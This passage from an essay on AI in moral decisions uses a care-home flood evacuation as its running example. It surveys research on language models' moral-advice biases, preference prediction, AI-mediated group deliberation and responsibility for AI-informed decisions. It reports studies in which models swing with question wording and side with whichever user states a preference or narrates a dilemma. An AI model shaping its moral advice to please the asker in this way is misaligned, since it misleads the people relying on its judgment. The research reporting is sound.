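Now suppose the county has issued no order and the home has no policy on refusals. Prochaska and Alfandre (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, ethics, and hospital medicine*, say that AI can quantify the trade-offs and describe relevant ethical frameworks, but which risks to accept for which benefits is a normative question. They point out that it may be permissible to forgo a life-sustaining treatment for one patient and provide it to another in identical clinical circumstances, because the two patients want different things. Similarly, Ruth and her neighbour may face the same 2% and 3% risks, but only Ruth has refused to go.

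MedEthEx was an early program meant to automate such judgments. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes how a medical ethicist trained it on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. For each possible response, she rated the intensity of four duties (respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just) and marked which response was right overall. The program then searched for a decision procedure that reproduced all her verdicts and applied it to new cases. It could not learn from two trainers who disagreed, and medical ethicists disagree about principles as well as cases. Its answer about Ruth would predict what one ethicist would advise, and the manager would still need a reason to defer to that ethicist.

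Large language models learn from far more people, so it is harder to know whose views their advice reflects. That advice can also change without notice. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, meaning it gave more weight to the total good and less to individual rights. A manager who asked about Ruth before and after such an update might get opposite answers, although nothing about Ruth had changed.

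### Changing the question changes the advice

In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared models with people in realistic dilemmas. Their first study used 22 problems and 285 participants from a representative American sample. In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, a tendency called omission bias. In a second study, with 474 participants, most models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Both biases appeared again in a third study, with 491 participants and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

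According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, rewording a question shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. In Ruth's case, a model's preference for inaction could look like respect for her autonomy, but the same model might recommend inaction just as readily if she had agreed to leave and the question was whether to send for a bus.

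The fourth study compared versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause of the biases. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that a version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both biases, while the version without fine-tuning and one fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments did not. Training models to give answers that people like therefore seems to have introduced the biases.

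Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, use the example of whether a hospital should override a patient's refusal of treatment, which is close to Ruth's. They gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, worded either as "They should" or as "They should not". Four small models endorsed the action 24% of the time under the first wording and rejected the prohibition 77% of the time under the second. The simple scoring counted both responses as endorsement. Commercial models were mostly steadier, but agreement between models fell from 73% to 59%.

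Someone who thinks the staff may move Ruth but don't have to can consistently reject both "They should move her" and "They should not move her". Elkins and Chun checked for this and found only one explicit judgment of that kind among 198 hand-coded responses. They also found that the simple scoring counted 38% too many endorsements, so the 77% overstates the real swing. The near absence of such judgments is also a problem, because the manager wants to know what she may do, and "permissible but not required" is one possible answer.

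The models that Cheung and colleagues tested date from 2024. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials on ten newer ones, using 20 established dilemmas. His method separates a model's stance from the pull of the question's form. Let $p_+$ be the probability that the model favours moving Ruth when "yes" means moving her, and $p_-$ the probability that it favours moving her when "no" means moving her. Then

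$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

Here $z$ measures the stance, from −1 (always against moving her) to +1 (always for), and $b$ measures the pull towards "yes" (positive) or "no" (negative). Take two invented models:

| | "Yes" to "Do you approve of moving her?" | "Yes" to "Do you oppose moving her?" | Stance $z$ | Pull $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model X** | 20% | 20% | 0 | −0.6 |
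| **Model Y** | 10% | 90% | −0.8 | 0 |

If the manager asks only whether the models approve of moving Ruth, both will usually answer "no". Model Y opposes the move, but model X has no view on it and just tends to answer "no".

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a pull of −0.91 in Huang's tests, most of it towards the word "no" and the rest towards whichever answer came last. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased at −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced their order, it had a pull of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. Asking both versions of a yes-or-no question would not have revealed this. More reasoning reduced only some of these effects, though Claude Opus 5 at its maximum setting showed only small ones. The pull was strongest on dilemmas where the model was close to undecided, and managers are most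 likely to want advice on cases that are hard to decide.

Open questions worked better. When Huang let models state a decision in their own words, two other models classifying the answers agreed on the decision 99.3% of the time. The decisions also matched the models' ratings of each course of action fairly well (median correlation 0.87). The manager should therefore ask "What should we do about Ruth, and why?" rather than a yes-or-no question.

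How she describes the situation may still matter. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) tested what happens when a user states a preference in a triage problem. With no stated preference, GPT-5.2 chose to save the young group 57% of the time. When the user preferred the young, this rose to between 79% and 94%, depending on the phrasing. When the user preferred the old, it also rose, to between 63% and 78%. A manager who preferred the old and tried to correct for models' tendency to agree with users would have corrected in the wrong direction.

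A firm, consistent answer is not necessarily a better one, either. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that was trained to argue about moral questions using rewards it gave itself. On a test of personal dilemmas, training reduced indirect, hedging answers from 25.5% to 6.2%. But when the same dilemma was told from both perspectives, the model still sided with the narrator each time in 44.0% of cases, down only slightly from 45.3%. Such a model might agree with a manager who describes Ruth as stubborn, and then with Ruth's daughter, who describes the manager as a bully.

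### Why people can rate unreliable advice highly

People nevertheless tend to like the moral advice that models give. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) compared GPT-4 with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. They took 20 dilemmas from the column, all published after the model's release, and gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a guide to style. The 187 participants included academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, as well as business students and members of the public. They did not know who wrote each reply. Participants who rated single replies found the two sources about equally useful, and those who saw both replies preferred GPT-4's in 57% of choices. The experts preferred GPT-4's in 55.5% of choices, which is too close to half to show a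 real preference in such a small group.

Meincke and colleagues also describe earlier research by Dillion and colleagues, in which people rated GPT-4o's advice as more trustworthy and correct, among other qualities, than advice from a representative sample of Americans and from the Ethicist.

In the second experiment, with 642 participants, 72.6% of those asked before seeing any advice preferred a human adviser. Among those who saw both replies, 53.2% preferred the human one when the sources were named and 46.3% when they were hidden. Part of the drop from 72.6% to 53.2% may reflect a change of question, since the first group chose whom they would like to ask, while the others chose which reply was more useful.

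These results are compatible with the evidence of bias because the two kinds of experiment measure different things. A reader who rates a reply sees one answer to one version of a question. Suppose a model advises against moving Ruth when the manager asks whether to move her, and against leaving her when the manager asks whether to leave her. Two groups of readers could each find the reply they saw thoughtful and well argued, and only someone who compared the two replies would notice that they can't both be right.

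Readers may also respond to style. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, found that 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those written by university undergraduates. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* attributes the difference to the language of the answers. Meincke and colleagues reduced this problem by having GPT-4 imitate Appiah's style, but fluent prose can still hide a bad argument. In 13% of the responses that Elkins and Chun coded by hand, the reasoning contradicted the model's stated decision.

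Testing whether a model's verdicts match most people's would not be enough either. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) compares this to mathematics, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would also reproduce their mistakes. None of this shows that GPT-4's replies to the column were worse than Appiah's, because there is no set of known correct answers to check either against. The ratings also don't show how far people would act on such advice, which Cheung and colleagues did not test.

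### Noticing what one had missed

Using a tool to raise considerations is easier to justify than using it to give a verdict. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports that some scholars want AI advisers to prompt reflection and challenge a user's assumptions rather than act as moral authorities. A verdict from an unstable source is hard to use because the manager can't tell whether a different wording would have reversed it, but she can often check a consideration for herself, whatever its source.

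For instance, a tool might prompt the manager to check whether Ruth objects to leaving or only to the bus, whether she has her hearing aids in, and whether someone she trusts could telephone her. It might also flag that a nurse who stays behind would face the flood too, so Ruth's refusal puts someone else at risk. The manager may not have thought of all this at midnight, with 99 other residents to move. Each suggestion is quick to read, and one of them could remove the need to decide whether to use force, since Ruth may be refusing only because nobody has told her that she can bring her cat.

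The same biases could still affect which considerations the tool lists. A model biased towards inaction might give five reasons to respect Ruth's refusal and one to override it, and the manager might choose the side with more reasons. The manager can reduce this risk by writing down her own reasons first, then asking the tool for the strongest case on each side. The ratings experiments don't show how well this works, because they measured whether people liked the advice, not whether it alerted them to something important they had missed.

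## Can an AI tool settle which outcomes are desirable and how to weigh them?

If Ruth changes her mind and agrees to leave, nobody has to decide whether to move her by force. The manager still has to decide whether to evacuate the home, and that depends on how bad the manager considers a death on the bus compared with a death in the flood.

Let a death caused by moving residents count $k$ times as much as a death from the flood. This is the weight that the earlier sensitivity check called $w$, and by the same arithmetic evacuation is right when

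$$p > 0.2k$$

At a flood probability of 30%, the manager should evacuate if $k = 1$, because the threshold is 20%, and stay if $k = 2$, because the threshold is 40%. She can't get $k$ from a forecast or from the records of past evacuations, because neither the river's rise nor the number of recorded deaths depends on the value she chooses.

But a better forecast can make $k$ matter less, just as another test could bring the two doctors who disagreed about steroids to the same decision. If the manager knew a flood was coming, she would evacuate for any $k$ below 5, and if she knew none was coming, she would stay whatever $k$ was.

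### Finding the options worth choosing between

Multi-objective optimisation is a family of methods for comparing options on several goals without first combining the goals into one score. It can narrow the choice before anyone settles on $k$:

1. List the options.
2. Score every option on each goal separately.
3. Discard an option if another does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one.
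4. Choose among the options that remain, which form the "Pareto frontier".

Suppose the flood probability is 30% and the manager could also move only the riverside wing (40 residents) or only the 30 frailest residents. She wants to avoid both deaths from moving people and deaths from the flood. The last three columns give the weighted loss, which is $k$ times the deaths from moving people plus the deaths from the flood.

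| Option | Deaths from moving | Deaths from flood | $k=1$ | $k=1.5$ | $k=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stay** | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | **3** |
| **Move the riverside wing** | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 | **2.7** | 3.1 |
| **Move the 30 frailest** | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| **Evacuate everyone** | 2 | 0 | **2** | 3 | 4 |

The third step removes the plan to move the 30 frailest, because moving the riverside wing causes fewer deaths both from the flood and on the buses, so no value of $k$ could make the removed plan the best option. Among the other three plans, fewer flood deaths always means more bus deaths. Moving the wing instead of staying prevents 1.5 expected flood deaths but causes 0.8 expected deaths on the buses, and the manager needs a weight to decide whether that is worth it. Evacuating everyone is best if $k$ is below 1.25, moving the wing is best between 1.25 and 1.875, and staying is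 best above that.

She could work this out by hand for four options. When there are thousands of combinations of residents, vehicles and destinations, software can search for the frontier by repeatedly varying the best plans it has found so far.

The frontier also depends on which goals are scored. Suppose the manager adds a third goal of uprooting as few residents as possible. Moving the 30 frailest uproots fewer people than moving the 40 in the wing, so the discarded plan returns to the frontier. Tretter writes in *Opportunities and challenges of AI-systems in political decision-making contexts* that, in a pandemic, a system that assesses only economic indicators, hospital occupancy and deaths may recommend measures that badly harm education or social justice, because its designers left those out. Even if such a system found its frontier perfectly, it could fail to show a minister a plan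 that kept the schools open.

### Values in the prediction target

Developers also make value judgments when they choose a prediction target, the quantity they train a system to predict. A well-known example is an algorithm that American health organisations used to find patients who needed extra care. According to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that the algorithm used future healthcare cost as a stand-in for need. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores.

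Suppose two hypothetical patients are equally ill. One sees several specialists and costs $10,000 a year, while the other lives far from a clinic and costs $6,000. If the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, it admits only the first, even if the cost predictions are perfect. With more accurate predictions, the programme would exclude the second patient more reliably.

*Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* reports that replacing the target would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The evidence is limited because Obermeyer and colleagues studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they later developed a fairer and more accurate version of the algorithm.

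The original mistake was partly factual, because cost does not measure illness equally well in groups with unequal access to care. But correcting that mistake doesn't settle what "need" means. Suppose extra nursing would give a moderately ill patient two more healthy years and a severely ill patient six more months. Someone who thinks help should go where it does the most good would choose the first patient, and someone who thinks it should go to the worst off would choose the second. Each view calls for a different target. Cost would have been the right target for an insurer that only wanted to find expensive patients.

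Doctors can sometimes identify such problems even when a model is opaque. In *Black-box AI in Medicine*, Mishra describes the worry that doctors can't tell which values an opaque model prioritises, but he argues that they can often deal with the ethical problems of opaque models without explanations of how the models reason. The cost algorithm partly supports him, because doctors only needed to know what it predicted, not how it worked, to question it. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* accordingly asks whether a model's target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

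Developers can face the same question before they build anything. A group planning a tool for resuscitation decisions described on a BMJ blog how they quickly ran into difficulty over whether it should predict the instruction in a patient's record or the one the patient would have wanted. The recorded instruction is much easier to find in hospital data, but a tool trained on it would learn to repeat past decisions, including any that went against the patient's wishes.

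### Asking people what they value

The most direct way to find someone's weights is to ask, but few people can name a value for $k$, so preference elicitation uses a series of choices instead. Suppose a tool asks the manager whether she would accept two deaths on the buses to prevent three in the flood, and she says yes. Her $k$ is then below 1.5. If she refuses to accept two deaths to prevent an expected 2.5, her $k$ is above 1.25. These two answers narrow her evacuation threshold to between 25% and 30%.

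This questioning seems to reveal a $k$ that she already held, but it can also help her form a view. Suppose she later says that she would never order a move that killed two people to save four, which implies a $k$ above 2 and conflicts with her earlier answers. A tool that averaged her answers would hide the conflict, while one that showed it to her would make her think about which answer she stands by. She might decide that the word "killed" had swayed her, or that it had reminded her of something important.

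People can state their values to a language model in ordinary words. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tested how such statements affect the model's clinical advice. The researchers extracted 22 cases from 98,759 notes of medical encounters, all ones where the best choice depends on the patient's preferences. They used two of these cases in the first phase. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

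On a scale of how aggressive the recommended treatment was, GPT-5.2 started at 4.0 in the heart case and 3.0 in the cancer case, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet started at 2.0 in both. The models' recommendations became significantly more aggressive when the patient prioritized a longer life or tolerated risk. They became less aggressive when the patient prioritized quality of life, disliked risk or preferred natural treatment.

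It is encouraging that these shifts are in the expected directions, but two cases can't show whether they are the right size. The different starting points matter more for a user who says nothing about values. A manager who asks two models whether to evacuate may get different answers because each model has, in effect, a different $k$, and $k$ may not appear in either answer.

### Predicting what someone would have wanted

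Arthur, a resident with advanced dementia, can't follow a discussion of the flood, so someone has to decide for him. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes two standards for such decisions. The decision-maker can choose what the patient would have chosen (substituted judgment) or what would most promote the patient's wellbeing (the best-interests standard).

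Substituted judgment requires predicting what the patient would want, and relatives are not very good at it. Researchers usually test them by asking a competent person what treatment they would want in an imagined illness, then asking a relative to guess the answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes an analysis of 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of people. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median accuracy of 71% in studies relevant to dementia, with a range of 33% to 100%. In one study of 50 pairs, relatives who had discussed the patient's preferences beforehand were considerably more accurate.

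*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, a second used information likely to be in health records, and a third added more about personal preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' own partners, and the best model was right 70.6% of the time.

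That result is impressive compared with partners' accuracy, but the tool would still be wrong about three people in ten. Its accuracy also depends on how common each answer is. If 65% of people wanted resuscitation, a tool that always answered "yes" would be right 65% of the time.

A prediction also doesn't settle what doctors should do. Suppose a tool gives a well-calibrated 40% chance that Arthur would want resuscitation. He probably wouldn't want it, but a doctor might still resuscitate him because they think letting someone die who wanted to live is much worse than reviving someone who didn't want to be revived. The relative weight of these two errors plays the same role as $k$, and the prediction doesn't include it.

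In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose a more ambitious tool, a language model trained on a person's own writings and other records. They have not finished a prototype. As evidence that it could work, they cite a study in which a model personalised with interview data predicted people's attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy. Two critics, Starke and Jox, thought it overly optimistic to expect such a tool soon, because language models can be inconsistent and sensitive to wording. Earp and colleagues call it ironic that Starke and Jox later helped develop the Swiss predictor.

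Nobody can fully check these predictions. An incapacitated patient can't confirm what they would have said before, and one who recovers may have changed because of the illness. Earp and colleagues accept this, but point out that it applies equally to a daughter's guess. They recommend comparing how well all the methods predict competent people's answers to hypothetical questions. This is a fair way to choose between predictors, but it can't show that people in a crisis still want what they said they would want in a survey.

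In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people with experience of deciding for a patient supported the idea of a tool that predicts the patient's preferences, but interviewees also thought that they, not the predictions, should determine how decisions are made. The other five wouldn't use a predictor because they decided by the patient's best interests. A more accurate tool would not change their minds, since they don't think the patient's preferences should decide the matter.

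A predictor can at best discover a preference that someone already had. If Arthur never thought about floods, he may have had no definite preference to discover. Earp and colleagues welcome the suggestion that a tool could draft a person's advance directive, the document that records their treatment wishes, while the person can still read and correct it. This would avoid much of the problem, because Arthur could have rejected a wrong guess, and a good draft might have prompted him to consider something new to him.

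### Helping a group to agree

An evacuation policy has to serve many residents who weigh outcomes differently. Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to help such groups find common ground. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people reach agreement when they deliberate under ideal conditions.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI system for drafting group statements on political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Participants, usually in groups of five, each wrote a private opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each participant would rank them. The system then used the predicted rankings to run a simulated election. Participants ranked the drafts it returned and wrote criticisms of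 the winner, and the system used the criticisms to produce revised statements for another vote.

The voting rule affects the result. Suppose five relatives score two draft evacuation policies out of 10. Policy X gets 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1, while policy Y gets 6 from everybody. A rule that compares average scores picks X (7.4 against 6), but a rule that compares the lowest scores picks Y (6 against 1). Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that a predecessor of the system tried both kinds of rule, one that gave everyone equal weight and one that considered only the most dissatisfied person. They see the choice of rule as a transparent way for designers to control how much influence a minority has. No voting rule can settle which kind of fairness the designers should prefer.

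In a comparison involving 439 people in 75 groups, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were randomly chosen participants who had some training and were promised a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the machine is better than professional mediators. In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. Members' positions moved closer together after mediated deliberation, but not when they only exchanged opinions.

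This last finding suggests that the process helped people form their views as well as recording them. But agreement does not always make things clearer. All 100 families might endorse the statement "Safety comes first, but we must respect residents' wishes", and the manager would know no more about $k$. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a deeper criticism by Volpe, who argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation. On Volpe's reading, even Habermas did not want people to structure deliberation around consensus. If two families have a real conflict, a well-written compromise could make it harder to see.

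In a later experiment, groups had to give their decisions as numbers, which are harder to fudge. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three decided how to split real donations among charities. In each of three rounds, groups discussed three charities by text for five minutes. The donations totaled $7,200, and groups that agreed more had more influence on where the money went.

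AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but there was little room for improvement because groups already agreed closely after talking (a median of 91 out of 100 in the first round). The facilitators did change what groups decided. In the second study, the Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with one type of facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with another. Based on the transcripts, this may be because the facilitators often repeated participants' proposed splits, including unusual ones, which made them more prominent. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so other researchers should try to replicate it.

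The split among charities is a set of weights, much like $k$. A facilitator that shifts the split by five points without anyone noticing has influenced the group's values, or at least how the group expressed them. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many said it included everyone, although the number of messages per person was about as unequal as before.

Inclusion is even harder when some members have more power. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) put 96 Koreans into groups of three seniors and one junior. In one version, an AI posted its own counterarguments. In another, it paraphrased what the junior had written privately and mixed this with its own points to hide who had written what. Decisions followed the seniors' preferences in 80% of cases across all conditions. The paraphrasing increased participation but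 made juniors feel less safe, because seniors discounted the messages as coming from a machine. A care assistant who disagreed with the manager and the doctor might face the same problems.

Groups may benefit more from AI facilitation when their problem is missing facts. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), group members had to share information to pick the best candidate. Facilitating the whole group worked best for bringing out the right candidate's exceptional qualities, though the sample was only 46 discussions. The researchers could measure success because this task had a correct answer, unlike deciding how to split donations among charities.

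Mediation also takes time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people must still read, write and return as a discussion develops, and it explores AI representatives that deliberate on their behalf. Representatives would require less attention from the families, but the families would miss the discussion that might have changed their minds.

### Are values too abstract for AI?

SAPEA takes a firmer position than most of this evidence supports. It argues that AI can't adequately represent many values because they are "abstract and hard to formalise", and that AI can't take part in democratic deliberation to negotiate conflicts between them. It supports these claims with ethical arguments rather than tests of elicitation or mediation tools.

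The first claim is too strong. Dignity has no unit of measurement, but a manager who can say how many prevented flood deaths would justify two deaths on the buses has formalised part of what she values. Language models don't need a formula, since the clinical models changed their advice when given plain statements of a patient's priorities.

Kidney allocation in the United States shows that people can turn contested values into rules for a computer to apply. Tessler and colleagues recount that in the early 2000s the allocation system considered time on the waiting list and expected extra years of life. Critics asked whether this was unfair to older people and whether it recognised medical urgency. Many rounds of public consultation led to a new algorithm that weighed ten variables, which doctors and patient groups widely praised. The process took 20 years, and the hard part was deciding what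 the algorithm should value, which a faster computer would not have done.

SAPEA's second claim depends on what counts as deliberating. The Habermas Machine drafted statements that people endorsed and improved them in response to criticism, so AI can contribute to a deliberation. But it has no stake in the outcome. *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation for Integrating Ethics into AI* argues that those affected are ultimately the ones entitled to present their interests. If that is right, a tool can help Ruth put her objection into words, but a simulated Ruth can't consent to a compromise for her. (Whether a tool could have the authority to decide is a separate question.)

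These tools can therefore reduce some uncertainty about values. A manager can use them to learn what residents want, notice that her own answers conflict, or find that families disagree about less than they thought. Each case involves something to find out, or someone who can reflect and change their mind. If two families understand each other perfectly and still want $k = 1$ and $k = 2$, a tool can calculate a compromise of 1.5, but it can't show that the compromise is better than either family's view.

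SAPEA also warns of moral deskilling, meaning that people may get worse at hard choices if they routinely leave them to language models or make them with a model's support. This is plausible, though it depends on how people use the tools. A manager gets no practice at weighing deaths if she copies a recommended $k$, but she gets more than she would alone if she has to resolve conflicts among her own answers.

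### When values have no common scale

Some pairs of values may have no $k$. Philosophers call two values incommensurable if no common scale measures both. Suppose the manager compares a peaceful last month for Arthur in his own room with three more months in an unfamiliar hospital, and judges neither to be better. If the two were equal, adding one more day of life in hospital would make the hospital option better. If she still can't rank them after adding the day, the original options were not equal.

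A sceptic could reply that a scale exists and the manager's judgment is too rough to detect a single day. She doesn't need to resolve this tonight, but whoever designs her tool should allow for it. A questionnaire that forces a choice every time will always produce a weight. It might return $k = 1.4$ both for someone with a settled view and for someone who found the options impossible to compare and picked answers at random.

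A better tool would accept "I can't compare these" as an answer and report a range. If the manager's answers show only that $k$ is between 1 and 2, her threshold is between 20% and 40%. She can evacuate if the probability of a flood is above 40% and stay if it is below 20%, without a more exact weight. Between those figures, the rule doesn't determine her choice. She can still choose for a reason, such as a promise to Arthur's family that he could stay in his room, but another manager could reasonably choose differently.

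Tessler and colleagues note that adding up the strength of people's preferences relies on the questionable assumption that these strengths can be compared between people. This method may also reward participants who exaggerate. Rankings avoid both problems but leave out how strongly people hold their preferences. With rankings, four families who slightly prefer to leave at dawn because the drive is easier would outvote a fifth whose mother's oxygen will run out at midnight.

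### The appearance of no alternative

A tool that gives a single recommendation hides all of these choices. Tretter fears that if even sceptical ministers follow such recommendations because nobody seems able to do better, the result could be technocracy. Experts and expert systems would then shape policy, public debate would lose its legitimacy, and citizens would do little more than approve what the experts propose.

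His argument confuses predicting outcomes better with weighing them better. Even if nobody can predict the pandemic or the river better than the tool, someone might still choose better weights. If a tool displays only "Evacuate: lowest expected loss", its recommendation is correct for $k = 1$, but a manager who sets $k$ at 1.5 should move just the riverside wing. She can reject the recommendation without claiming to know more about floods than the tool's developers do.

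There is little direct evidence on how often people see a recommendation as the only option. The charity experiment gives Tretter some indirect support, since facilitators may have shifted real money just by repeating certain proposals. But participants in the property-price experiments readily ignored advice that looked very uncertain.

Designers can show the options on the frontier and the weights at which the best choice changes. At a 30% flood probability, the manager would see three plans and two values of $k$, which she could read in seconds. If the frontier contained 300 plans, somebody would have to decide which ones to leave off the screen.

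## Who is responsible for a decision that an AI tool has informed?

Anyone who leaves plans off the manager's screen influences her decision, but only she signs the order. Suppose the county has issued no evacuation order, and the tool gives a 12% chance of flooding and displays "Stay: lowest expected loss". The manager keeps everyone in place, the river rises, and ten residents die. An inquiry finds that rain runs off a new housing estate upstream much faster than it ran off the fields that were there before. The tool's training records ended before builders finished the estate. With newer records, the tool would have put the probability at 35%, and she would have evacuated the residents.

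Four parties might have to answer for the deaths:

| Party | What it controlled | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| **Manager** | The order to stay or leave | Any sign on her screen that the records were old |
| **County civil-protection authority** | Official evacuation orders | Knowledge of which records the tool used |
| **Weather forecaster** | The rainfall forecast, which was accurate | Any say in how others turned rain into a flood probability |
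| **Tool developer** | The training records, the weight given to each kind of death, and the wording on the screen | Knowledge of the estate and of the residents |

The county knew about the estate and the developer knew how old the records were, but nobody knew both.

### The responsibility gap

Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where several parties might be responsible, but none of them seems to have had the knowledge and control that moral responsibility normally requires. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) gives the example of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian who died in 2018 when a self-driving Uber car hit her. The parties who might have been responsible included the car's designers, its software engineers, the test driver on board, the legislators who allowed it on public roads, and Uber itself.

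He also discusses a case from Baum and colleagues that is closer to the care home's. Herbert, a personnel executive, rejects a job applicant named April because an accredited AI tool recommended it. The tool is biased against Black women, but it gives no reasons, and Herbert justifiably believes that it has no such bias. Kozlovski asks whether Herbert is responsible for the discrimination in any of three senses. Herbert isn't to blame, because he was in no position to know that he was discriminating. (Kozlovski calls this "accountability", which is narrower than the duty to explain a decision and face the consequences.) He isn't answerable either, since he can explain why he followed the tool but not why it recommended rejecting April. The discrimination also isn't attributable to him, meaning that it doesn't express his values.

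The manager with the 12% figure is in a similar position. She is still accountable, because the inquiry can question her and her employer can dismiss her. But she can tell the inquiry little more than that the tool gave a low figure.

Babushkina, in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, argues that using AI does not excuse the user. She imagines someone deciding whether to adopt an animal they can't see, with only an AI's estimate of how likely it is to be a dog. The system has a high reported success rate, but it identifies wolves by the snow behind them. She wants this person to think about responsibility before taking the animal home, while they can still prevent harm, and to ask whether the output is a good reason to believe anything. In her view, users still act freely and can get relevant information, so they may be to blame for their ignorance unless somebody deceived or forced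 them.

That is too much to expect of a manager at midnight, who can't audit training data while the river rises. But she or the company that bought the tool could have asked a month earlier how old the records were. Much of the apparent gap in responsibility disappears once an inquiry looks at those earlier choices. Herbert's case is harder because he had good reason to trust the accreditation, so an inquiry would have to ask what the accreditors had checked.

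Another kind of gap comes from dividing up the work. Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, distinguish the analysts who build decision tools from the decision-makers who use them. Analysts have to settle general rules long before any real case arises, while decision-makers know the exceptions from experience but can't turn all their knowledge into rules. Some problems then go unaddressed because each side assumes the other is dealing with them.

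The running example is planning delivery rounds. Someone who plans a round by hand rarely finds the shortest route, which leaves drivers some slack. Software can remove that slack, leaving drivers worse off. The client may have asked for maximum productivity, or an analyst may have imposed it without noticing by choosing to minimise distance.

Similarly, neither the county nor the developer took responsibility for the housing estate. The county could fix this by making one official responsible for telling the developer when the valley changes.

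### The moral crumple zone

People may still blame someone even when, in theory, no one is responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, despite having little control over the system. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

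The manager is an obvious candidate for responsibility because her name is on the order, but people she has never met chose the records the tool uses and the wording it displays. If the developer's contract states that the tool only supports decisions, the developer can cite that clause to deny responsibility after any disaster.

But not everyone who takes the blame is in a crumple zone. If the manager had seen water in the car park and ignored it because the screen showed "Stay", she would have had enough knowledge and control to deserve some of the blame.

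### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control is a standard for designing systems so that someone can properly answer for what the systems do. The idea comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where a human supervisor may achieve little if the weapon acts too fast to follow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed it into a philosophical framework with two conditions, tracking and tracing.

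Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Kozlovski explains that "system" covers the software and the people, rules and institutions around it. The care home meets this condition if Ruth's refusal, or the news that a resident's oxygen is running out, can change what happens to them. A nurse who can move someone up the evacuation list is enough to meet it, even if the software that produced the list doesn't take oxygen into account.

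Tracing requires at least one person to understand what the system can do and to recognise their own moral responsibility for its behaviour. Kozlovski notes that just naming the test driver as responsible would not have met this condition in the Uber case. The responsible person also needs suitable training and a technically feasible way to act. If the care company installs the flood tool on Monday and tells the night manager on Tuesday that she is responsible for it, tracing fails and she is in a crumple zone, where she would take the blame for failures she had little control over.

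Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A floodgate that closes automatically at a water level engineers chose and understand could satisfy both. Approval alone is also not enough, because a manager who approves every recommendation without reading it could fail both.

### When the reasons don't single out one action

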